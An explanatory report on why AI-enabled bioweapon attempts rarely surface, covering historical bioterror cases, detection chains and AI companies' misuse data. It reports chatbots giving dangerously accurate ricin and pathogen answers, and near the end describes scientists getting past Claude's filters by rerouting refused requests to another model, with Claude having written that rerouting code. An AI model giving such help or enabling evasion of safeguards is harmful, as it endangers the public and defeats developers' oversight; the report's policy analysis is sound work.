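# Why evidence of AI-enabled bioweapon attempts is scarce before any attack, and what that means for prevention

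## The question and the public record so far

A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison produced by a living thing, used to do harm. Since chatbots came into general use at the end of 2022, biologists, AI companies and governments have debated whether these systems could help someone make one. As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed biological attack that AI made possible, and the two sides of this debate draw opposite conclusions from its absence.

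Sceptics largely take the public record at face value. Chatbots have been around for four years, and by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some of those users presumably want to kill people, but as far as anyone knows, none has started an epidemic. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) objected to headlines that gave the impression AI had put sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone malicious. After interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, Olvera argued in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that germs are hard to turn into weapons and don't work well as weapons. Attackers can't aim a virus or choose when it spreads, and vaccinating their own side first would reveal the plan. Because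 AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, Olvera thinks it has not yet had much effect on which weapon an attacker would choose.

People who favour precaution mostly accept the record but deny that it settles anything. A contagious agent can go on killing far from where it was released, so the first clear proof that AI had helped might be the catastrophe itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, warned in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that AI lends intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that if killing millions became easy, sooner or later one of them would do it. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, used an October 2026 speech on threats to the country to describe AI's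 effect on bioweapons as "not yet realised" but also as the misuse of AI that concerned him most.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. In 2025, without an attack to prompt them, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a beginner develop a biological weapon. Failing to rule out a danger is a much lower bar for action than demonstrating one, and a good part of the disagreement is about whether it is the right bar.

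### Attempts, uplift and who is doing what with which AI

People on the two sides often count different things, so the terms need defining. An *attempt* is an effort to obtain, make or release a biological agent or toxin in order to harm, whether or not it succeeds. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were an attempt, and a failed batch of toxin made in a home kitchen to hurt someone would be one too. An attempt is *AI-enabled* only if an AI system's help made a real difference to what the person could do. A chatbot would meet that test if it found the mistake in a procedure its user had failed at for months, but not if it only repeated the first page of a web search.

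*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than with other sources such as the internet. If 10 in 100 beginners could finish a laboratory task with a search engine and 15 in 100 could with a chatbot, the uplift would be 5 in 100. A *precursor* is an early or failed step towards an attack, such as asking a chatbot for instructions or ordering equipment with no legitimate use for it.

The *base rate* is how often a kind of event happens in a given population or period, before anyone considers particular evidence. For ricin, a poison from castor seeds, *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. That is roughly one a year, and nearly all of them happened before chatbots existed. *Dual use* describes research or knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. *Experts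 warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's example that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

"AI" here covers both chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude gather scattered information, explain it in ordinary language, and help with planning and troubleshooting. The companies that run the best-known ones can refuse requests and close accounts. Biological design tools predict or design proteins and genomes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, where working out a single one used to take months or years. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. According to Transformer, most design tools are open source and have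 no guardrails, but they are hard for non-specialists to use. Its reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. A beginner trying to copy a known agent would therefore get more help from a chatbot, while an expert trying to create a new one would need the design tools. That division may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to run the specialist tools for users and explain the output in plain words.

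The user's skill matters as much as the software. Most company tests and headlines are about novices, who have no laboratory training, but most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about people who already have skills, such as a disgruntled virologist. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher in science and international security at King's College London, takes a similar view. She says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian analysis, that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it.

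Nobody knows how many such people there are. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague working at night. State programmes are a third case. The US State Department assesses that Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons, but states have their own scientists and strong reasons to hide their work, so the lack of public cases is almost worthless as evidence about them.

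### The record as of December 2026

The nearest case to an AI-enabled attempt comes from India. On 7 November 2025, anti-terrorism police in Gujarat, acting on a tip-off, stopped a doctor's car and found three pistols and about four litres of castor oil. An official told ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* that the doctor had started making ricin but had not finished, and that police had no details yet of how he meant to use it. India's National Investigation Agency later charged him and two other men with planning a mass poisoning for the Islamic State group, as Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reported in May 2026. No court has yet tested these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* points out. In August, Chavda (2026) reported in *અમદાવાદ* that a special court had refused the doctor bail, reasoning that a medical professional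 must have known how dangerous ricin is.

Alexe's account of the doctor's AI use relies on an assessment by a private firm, Indago Technologies. It found that he had used ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers, and had not managed to isolate the toxin. The agency's own statement, as quoted by Hindustan Times, does not mention AI. According to Digi24, it is unclear whether the chatbot's answers contributed anything. If the charges hold up, this was an attempt, and the doctor probably used AI in it. But someone with a medical degree could have looked up suppliers with a search engine alone, and nobody has shown that the chatbot made a real difference.

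News from the last few months does not change the picture. At the start of October 2026, a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man on charges of possessing ricin (Phillips, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, 2026). He was previously convicted over a 2012 plot to bomb a bridge (K99.1FM, *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin*, 2026). AI does not appear in either account, so the case looks like part of the long-standing base rate of ricin cases.

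In November, a husband sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had helped his wife plan to poison him and had answered questions about a toxic plant (Hindustan Times, *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*). Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Even if every allegation were true and the use of a plant toxin technically met the definition, one person poisoning another is very different from the attacks that governments worry about.

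Two bombings in 2025 show that violent people do use chatbots, and that investigators can find the evidence and are willing to publish it. In January a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and in May a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The authorities said that both attackers had consulted an AI chatbot about explosives, as NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) recounts. This somewhat supports the sceptics, because if a known biological attack of the past few years had relied heavily on a chatbot, the public would have had a fair chance of hearing about it. The comparison is limited, though, because an explosion leads police to the attacker's phone the same day, while a failed experiment in a spare room doesn't alert anyone.

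AI companies have also disclosed worrying uses of their systems that fall short of attempts. Most prominently, in September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for risky biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). None of these disclosures involves software acting by itself, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever begun a biological weapons project on its own.

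### Four explanations of the silence

There are four main explanations for why no AI-enabled attack has come to light, and they can all be partly true. A government would spend its money differently depending on which one it believed.

The plainest explanation is that hardly anybody tries. David Manheim, who founded a research association concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism: "They're busy." American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. If lack of interest is the main reason, restrictions on chatbots inconvenience many honest users to stop very few attackers, and police and intelligence work on those few is a better use of resources. Amodei challenges this reasoning. Perhaps people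 seldom try partly because they know they would fail, in which case attempts would become more common if bioweapons became easier to make.

A second possibility is that people do try, but fail or go unnoticed. Alexe reports that none of the 40-odd ricin plots caused mass casualties, because the plotters generally produced crude material of very low purity. The Indian police had a tip-off, and without it there might have been no public case. Alexe also argues that early planning used to leave traces, such as odd purchases or visits to laboratories, and that some of it now happens in chatbot conversations, which outsiders can hardly observe. On this view, the priority is detection through checks on synthetic DNA orders, channels for companies to report suspicious users, and routine requests for chat records by investigators. Action is more urgent than under the first explanation, because someone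 who has failed unnoticed can try again with a better model.

Evidence may also be scarce because AI does not yet help enough. In one laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to chatbots from mid-2025 made no significant difference, according to Transformer. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* argues more generally that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and the existing skills of the people involved, and that weapons development still needs repeated real-world testing. If this explanation is right, it supports testing new models often and tightening restrictions when the results change. Any reassurance is likely to be temporary, because a year without known attempts using 2024 models is weak evidence about the risk from 2026 models.

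The last explanation is that developers' safeguards, namely refusals, filters on questions and answers, and account bans, are stopping harmful use. If so, the right policy is to keep them and extend them to systems that lack them. Relaxing them because nothing has happened would be a bad mistake, since they would be the reason nothing had happened. But safeguards cannot fully explain the absence of known attacks. Companies added many of the stronger ones only in 2025, and most biological design tools have none, yet there is no known AI-enabled attack from the earlier years or involving the unguarded tools.

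The public record cannot separate these explanations because different combinations of attempts and safeguards can produce the same number of publicly known cases. The number of AI-enabled attempts that the public hears about in a year is roughly the number of people who try with AI's help, times the share who get past the safeguards, times the share of those to whom the AI makes a real difference, times the *visible share*, the fraction of such attempts that become publicly known. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people try in a year, 1 in 10 gets past the safeguards, the AI makes a real difference to 1 in 10 of those, and 1 in 5 of the resulting cases becomes public. The public would then hear of 0.2 cases a year, or one every five years. The result would be the same if 1,000 people tried and the safeguards stopped all but 1 in 100. In either scenario, several years without a publicly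 known case would be unsurprising. Without the safeguards, however, the first scenario would produce 2 publicly known cases a year and the second would produce 20, and in both there would be four cases the public didn't hear about for every one it did.

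## Why few attempts are made and fewer are recognised

An AI-enabled bioweapon attempt reaches the public record only after many steps. Somebody has to want to hurt a lot of people, choose a germ or toxin over a bomb or a gun, have the skill and the laboratory to produce it, and go through with the plan. Other people then have to notice something, realise that it was deliberate, find the culprit, establish that an AI system made a real difference, and say so in public. Cases drop out at every step, which reduces the danger if it happens before anyone makes an attempt but otherwise only makes the danger harder to see.

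### Few people want mass harm, and fewer choose biology

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, searched open sources for every twentieth-century case in which someone reportedly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. The February 2001 revision lists 269 cases. Leaving aside alleged state operations, Carus could confirm 180, and 137 of those were only threats or hoaxes. In 21 cases someone obtained and used an agent, and 16 of those were crimes with private motives such as revenge or money. Carus could confirm only five terrorist groups that used or tried to use a biological agent, and only one of them, the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon, verifiably made anyone ill.

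Even among people who turned to biological agents, few wanted to kill on a large scale. Carus names two groups that clearly did. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult, and R.I.S.E. was a small American group of the 1970s that hoped to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again. The Rajneeshees wanted to make voters too ill to vote. A British group called Dark Harvest dumped contaminated soil outside a defence laboratory to protest against the anthrax that wartime tests had left on a Scottish island.

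Other catalogues give different totals. According to *Going Viral*, an analysis of how COVID-19 affected the risk of bioterrorism, the Global Terrorism Database contains more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019, of which 38, or about 1 in 5,000, involved biological weapons. POICN, a database covering non-state groups and unconventional weapons, had 107 bioterrorist incidents at its 2017 update. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk analysis with 42 bioterrorism incidents and 24 biological crimes, and reports that other estimates of their combined frequency range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year.

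| Catalogue | Period | What it includes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carus, all confirmed cases | 1900–2000 | Terrorists, criminals and unknown culprits; use, possession, interest, threats and hoaxes | 180 |
| Carus, confirmed terrorist cases | 1900–2000 | The same acts, by groups or people with a cause | 27 |
| Global Terrorism Database, cited in *Going Viral* | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks with biological weapons | 38 |
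| POICN, cited in *Going Viral* | up to 2017 | Bioterrorist incidents, a wider class than attacks | 107 |
| 2015 risk analysis, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 1972–2014 | Bioterrorism incidents | 42 |
| The same analysis | 1990–2015 | Biological crimes | 24 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each compiler counts. Carus's 180 cases fall to 43 when threats and hoaxes are excluded. The Global Terrorism Database records attacks, so it omits plots that ended during preparation. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* uses a database that excludes purely criminal cases, although criminals are the most common kind of user in Carus's list.

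The number of known cases also depends on how hard researchers look. At an early stage, Carus knew of 12 terrorist cases, three of them from the 1990s. By 2001 he knew of 27, including 19 from the 1990s, partly because new cases had occurred and partly because further research had turned up old ones. Carus notes that 153 of the 180 confirmed cases date from the 1990s and infers that interest was growing fast. That may be right, but 94 of the 153 have no clear culprit and are nearly all anthrax hoaxes, and nobody had published a systematic list of cases until 1995.

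All these catalogues include only cases that somebody noticed, recognised and reported, so they can't show directly how many attempts took place. They do support the weaker conclusion that terrorists rarely choose biology. Suppose that only 1 in 20 biological attacks reached the Global Terrorism Database, while every bombing did. The true number of biological attacks would then be 760 instead of the recorded 38, still less than half a percent of terrorist attacks.

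The practitioners Olvera interviewed say biological attacks are rarely attempted because people who use violence for a purpose pick the tool most likely to achieve it. For nearly any purpose, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker to prepare, easier to use and more predictable than a disease. *Going Viral* adds that a group with limited aims would have to accept infecting its own supporters, since COVID-19 showed how little anyone can control where a contagious disease spreads. This reasoning applies to most terrorists, who have a cause and a public to win over, but not to the few who want to end or remake the world, because hardly any other weapon available to them could kill on that scale.

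Even a group of that kind can come to doubt that biological weapons work. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that after repeated failures, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve gas, and killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### Skill, a laboratory and nobody watching

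Carus found abundant evidence that some people wanted to cause mass casualties with disease but lacked the ability. Lentzos and colleagues argue that handling skill is a bigger obstacle than obtaining material. Living organisms change and respond to small differences in treatment, so developing a weapon from them takes a long period of trial and error. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum, similarly says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a suitably trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

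*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides the path from intention to release into six steps and roughly rates the chance of completing each one. It rates the chance as high for forming the intention, making a plan and finding the biological data, low for making the agent and testing it, and medium for releasing it. These ratings are illustrative judgements, since nobody has the data to measure the chances. If they are about right, an AI system that only improves planning makes an already easy step easier, and it is more important to watch for AI's effects on laboratory work and release.

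The two specialists who told Olvera how many Americans could misuse viral genomes reached very different totals. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 faculty members and doctoral students in the life sciences. He assumed that about 75% can do the basic genetic work, that 20 to 30% of those have access to the right equipment, and that about a third of those with access could work out the method from published protocols. He estimated the total at 6,000 to 10,000. Multiplying his figures gives 5,000 to 7,500, but this discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the two specialists' totals. Including the private sector could raise his estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 3, to between 9,000 and 30,000.

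Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with a larger population of 400,000 to 700,000, including technicians and industry workers with doctorates. He assumed that 1 in 10 knows how to carry out a particularly difficult step, that 1 in 10 laboratories has the equipment, and that 1 person in 100 could work there unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take. That leaves 40 to 70 people.

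Almost the whole gap comes from the assumption about supervision. Before applying it, Montague estimates 4,000 to 7,000 people, not far from Sharkey's academic figure of 6,000 to 10,000, because Montague's larger starting population offsets his stricter assumptions about knowledge and equipment. If Sharkey also assumed that only 1 in 100 could work unobserved, his figure would fall to 60 to 100. They therefore disagree mainly about whether colleagues would notice, and less about how hard the biology is.

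Nobody seems to have measured how often a scientist could get away with this. The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that supervision can be weaker than Montague assumes. The FBI eventually blamed an Army microbiologist, citing, among other evidence, the unusually long hours he had spent alone in his laboratory at night in the weeks before the letters were mailed. Nobody acted on those hours at the time, so a person with a legitimate reason to be in a laboratory may not need to hide there.

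Capable people can also fail. Aum spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and its senior members included a physician and a head of biology who had done doctoral studies in virology. According to Bleek, the biological programme had so many weaknesses that fixing any one of them would probably not have saved it. He also thinks that Aum's bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task. A more careful group might therefore get further, and one failed programme is weak evidence of how another would fare.

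### Could AI separate ability from training?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the essay from which Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei argues that present safety depends on people who can make a biological weapon seldom wanting to commit mass murder, and that AI could change this. Anyone with that ability today has usually spent many years in training. People who complete the training tend to be disciplined and to have careers they would not want to lose, while people who want to kill thousands of strangers seldom have the patience for a doctorate. If AI supplied the ability without the training, the number of potential attackers would depend on how many people want to kill, rather than on the much smaller number who can also make a weapon today.

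Suppose that 1 person in a million would release a deadly germ if able to. Among 10,000 capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI made 10 million people capable, that number would be 10, a thousand times as many. The increase would be even larger if scientists are less inclined to murder than the average person.

The idea that training and murderous intent rarely go together has reasonable support, since so few of the biologists who graduate every year attack anyone. As Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". But trained people do appear in the record, including Aum's virologist, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case and a doctor whom police arrested in Gujarat in 2025. Carus also describes a Japanese physician, Mitsuru Suzuki,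 who allegedly infected colleagues and patients because he was angry about how his superiors treated him. These cases weaken Amodei's claim about temperament but fit his claim about ability, since trained people would dominate the record if a lack of skill were keeping everyone else out.

It is less clear that AI could supply everything that training now does. Sharkey's and Montague's figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if an AI system gave every laboratory worker the missing knowledge. Without Sharkey's assumption that only a third could work out the method, his academic estimate would rise from 6,000–10,000 to 20,000–30,000. Montague could drop his 1-in-10 assumption about the difficult step, which would raise his estimate from 40–70 to 400–700. An increase of three to ten times is serious, but it is far short of a thousandfold because most people would still lack equipment,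 practical skill and time to work unobserved. The trial with 153 novices, which found no significant effect, also suggests that the increase would be limited.

Automated laboratories could eventually do the hands-on work, and Olvera lists them among the developments that might change the situation. Transformer judged in early 2026 that such work still involved too many complex steps to automate fully. So for now, Amodei's argument applies better to people with some scientific training than to the "otherwise average" people he writes about. His further worry, that AI could help experts cause even greater destruction, doesn't depend on untrained people gaining skill.

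One reply to Amodei is Olvera's point that AI makes other weapons easier too. If every option becomes easier, the simplest is still the simplest, and an attacker has no new reason to switch to biology. Aum's history partly supports this, since even a cult that wanted to bring on the apocalypse turned to chemistry when biology failed.

The reply works for people who choose weapons by convenience. It is weaker for anyone whose aim requires an epidemic, because a better bomb would not serve that aim. It also concerns how easy weapons are relative to each other, while the danger depends on whether a biological attack is feasible at all. Suppose a bomb takes one month to prepare and an epidemic takes ten years. If AI halves both times, the bomb is still 120 times quicker, but someone willing to spend five years and not ten can now prepare the epidemic. Aum did turn to chemistry, but only after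 returning to biology several times between 1990 and 1993, despite earlier failures.

### Being noticed, and being recognised as deliberate

A failed release may leave nothing to notice. In early 1990, members of Aum used trucks to spray a liquid they believed contained a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. According to Bleek, nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing.

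Three years later the cult tried again, this time with anthrax, and people did notice something. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the events. On 29 June 1993, residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained about a foul smell from Aum's headquarters. On 1 July the environmental health office received 118 complaints, and neighbours reported a mist coming from the roof. Officials had already asked to inspect the building and been refused. They collected samples of a dark fluid from its outside wall and refrigerated them, but nobody tested them for germs. The cult agreed to stop and move out, and the incident was soon largely forgotten.

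The public did not learn what the smell had been until Asahara's arraignment on 23 May 1996, almost three years later. The police had begun to uncover the biological programme only after the subway attack of March 1995. A laboratory examined the one remaining sample between 1999 and 2001 and found a strain of anthrax that vets use as a vaccine and that is generally harmless to healthy people. When researchers telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities in the area in 1999, none remembered a patient with anthrax or an unexplained illness resembling it.

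Much about the programme stayed unknown even after the arrests. Japanese investigators concentrated on chemical weapons because those had killed people. Bleek writes that apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about biological weapons until Danzig, Sageman and colleagues did so for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), two decades after the first releases. According to *Anthrax revisited*, the police uncovered only a small fragment of the programme. If the cult had stopped before 1995, the release at Kameido might still be recorded only as an odour complaint.

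An attempt can be noticed before anything is released. A member may talk, a supplier may become suspicious, or the police may arrive for another reason. A tip-off exposed the attempt in Gujarat. In late 2001, after US forces had entered Afghanistan, American officials there reported on al-Qaida's failed efforts with anthrax. But warning signs are useful only if somebody acts on them. The Los Angeles Times (2001) describes complaints about Aum from neighbours, parents, former members and journalists, as well as suspicious chemical purchases by its front companies. This information was available before the subway attack, but the Japanese police put it together only afterwards.

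When people fall ill, doctors and health officials usually look for a natural cause first, and they are usually right. Many attackers rely on this. Carus observes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, since success often depends on nobody realising the outbreak was intentional. Some would-be murderers were drawn to biological agents because they expected the death to look natural.

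The salmonella poisonings in Oregon nearly passed as an accident. In September 1984, Rajneeshee members contaminated food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500 people, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that patients began to report food poisoning on 9 September and that local doctors identified the bacterium within four days. Eventually, 751 people fell ill. In November, investigators put the outbreak down to poor food handling. That explanation fitted the evidence poorly, because takeaway customers had stayed well, and so had guests at private banquets who ate the same food prepared by the same staff.

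In February 1985 Congressman James Weaver told the House of Representatives that the circumstances pointed to sabotage and called for a criminal investigation of the cult. Many people dismissed him as paranoid and prejudiced. The truth came out because the commune collapsed amid other legal troubles. Members confessed, and investigators found a vial of the same strain in a hidden laboratory. The cult's chief organiser, Ma Anand Sheela, pleaded guilty in April 1986, 19 months after the first patients fell ill. Carus points out that no official account appeared until 1997, when the medical journal JAMA published *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* by Török, Tauxe and colleagues.

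Doctors and laboratories in Oregon quickly identified the bacterium and traced most infections to particular restaurants, but these findings could not explain why the bacterium was there. They needed confessions to learn the motive, and if the cult had not collapsed, the official explanation might still be careless kitchen staff. A deliberate outbreak could also go unnoticed among the outbreaks that nobody fully explains. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* reviewed 1,099 field investigations by US disease detectives between 1988 and 1999 and found that 41 had never identified the agent. There is no reason to think that any of the 41 was an attack, but they show that unsolved outbreaks are ordinary enough not to raise suspicion by themselves.

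States can hide much larger events. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* puts the death toll at 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. With so little information, outsiders could also overestimate the harm. A text in the Jewish Virtual Library cites a 1991 estimate of 400 to 1,200 deaths, at least six times the later figure of 66.

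The Sverdlovsk accident came from a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised not to have, under a treaty in force since 1975. The programme employed tens of thousands of people across military plants and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. Western governments understood its scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A terrorist cell has no police force or state press to protect its secrets, but it has far fewer people who might defect.

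### Finding the culprit, proving the AI link and going public

The 2001 anthrax attack was recognised within days, but the search for the sender took almost seven years. Recognition was quick because the first case, diagnosed in early October, was the first inhalational anthrax in the United States since 1976, and investigators recovered letters containing the powder. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* reports 22 cases by 20 November, five of them fatal. The FBI first spent a long time investigating a scientist whom the Justice Department later cleared. In August 2008 it publicly named Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist. He had killed himself the week before, and no court ever tested the case against him.

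Investigators in that case had ample funding, physical evidence and a small number of laboratories that could have been the source. They have much less to work with when someone has made a failed batch of toxin and already poured it down a drain.

To establish an AI link, investigators need to identify the culprit and obtain that person's conversations with the AI system. They may find these on a phone or computer, or get them from the company if it kept them and the investigators think to ask. If the person downloaded a model and ran it at home, there is no company record. Even a complete transcript shows only that the person used AI, not whether the help mattered, which remains unresolved in the Gujarat case. Prosecutors have little reason to find out, because possessing a toxin with intent to harm is a crime however the suspect learned to make it.

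Some cases that get this far may never enter the public record. Police hold back evidence before a trial, intelligence agencies protect their sources, and governments may worry about copycats. Carus worked only from open sources and allows that there may be other cases nobody has publicly identified. AI companies face the same limitation. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic admitted that restrictions on access to information left it with a "limited understanding of the threat actors". Some officials may therefore know of attempts that neither the public nor the developers have heard about, or they may know of none.

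### Twenty attempts, one public case

The later links in the chain quickly reduce the number of recorded cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 people or groups make an attempt in a given year, and AI makes a real difference to 10 of them.

| What has to happen | Chance | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes an attempt | – | 20 |
| The authorities notice something | 2 in 5 | 8 |
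| They recognise it as a deliberate biological attempt | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| They find the culprit | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| The case becomes public | 1 in 2 | 1 |

None of these chances looks extreme, but together they mean that only 1 in 20 attempts becomes public. If AI-enabled attempts are as likely as the others to come to light, half of the public cases will be AI-enabled, or one every two years. If investigators can prove AI's contribution in 1 in 5 of those, the public would see about one proven AI-enabled attempt every ten years, although 100 AI-enabled attempts would have taken place in that time.

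In reality the chances would vary greatly between attempts. An attack that filled several hospitals would be very hard to miss, although investigators in Oregon did not suspect a crime even with 751 patients. Most of the attempts missing from the record would be failures that hurt nobody. That makes their absence less alarming, but some of the people behind them would be free to try again, as Aum did.

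The total also depends heavily on the guesses. With the same 20 attempts a year, the public would hear of about five cases a year if each of the four chances were 7 in 10, but only one every six years if each were 3 in 10.

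## What AI companies see, and why a flagged account proves little

The earliest trace of an AI-enabled attempt may be a question in a private chat log that hardly anyone except the chatbot's company can read. AI companies therefore hold evidence about precursors to an attack that police and health agencies lack. Some of this evidence became public in 2026 through a newspaper investigation of ChatGPT and an Anthropic report on the misuse of Claude.

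### What people asked ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal published an investigation on 25 July 2026 whose sources were current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. The newspaper found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

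Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, describes several exchanges from early 2026. Some users asked how to spread germs through the air, and one asked how to cause a measles outbreak that the vaccine would not stop. Another received detailed instructions for making ricin and mentioned killing his parents. Experts in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. Employees said a high-school biology student could have followed some of the instructions.

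OpenAI closed the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no federal law required it to. The company says it contacts the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports.

The investigation leaves the users' intentions largely unknown. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the people who put similar questions to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok meant harm or were testing the systems. A tester's questions can look exactly like an attacker's. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes how the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, asked ChatGPT in 2023 for help assembling a pathogen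 that could kill large numbers of people. He did it to demonstrate the danger to the White House, but anyone who saw only the chat log would have had good reason to be alarmed. Novelists, students and bored teenagers ask alarming questions too. The ricin user's case is harder to explain away because he mentioned killing his parents, but that remark could have been anything from a plan to a tasteless joke.

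There is also no public sign that these users bought materials or tried to make anything. Under the definitions used here, their questions were at most precursors. The experts judged whether the answers were correct on paper, which doesn't show that a beginner could carry them out or couldn't have found the same information elsewhere. Pearl thinks that, for now, a reliable book is probably more dangerous than a chatbot.

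Even the rate of such requests is uncertain. Pearl says the hundreds of users made them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts users from that summer onwards. Employees told the Journal that questions about mass violence were increasing. That could mean more people want to kill, but the number would also rise if more people used chatbots or companies got better at spotting such questions.

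### Anthropic's five cases

By contrast, the five biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) involve working scientists, several of them at state-supported or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. It believes that no company in any industry had previously published evidence that its platform might have been misused to develop biological weapons.

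| Research | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application, but not later editing | Editing research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, but not on older ones | Data analysis, study design and editing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Did not block it | A complete grant application |
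| A catalogue of venom toxins and software for designing new ones | Largely did not block it | Building the catalogue and the software |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Largely did not block it | Design work and progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application implied that the researchers were civilians, but they would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and used another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code for this rerouting, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the virus research continued.

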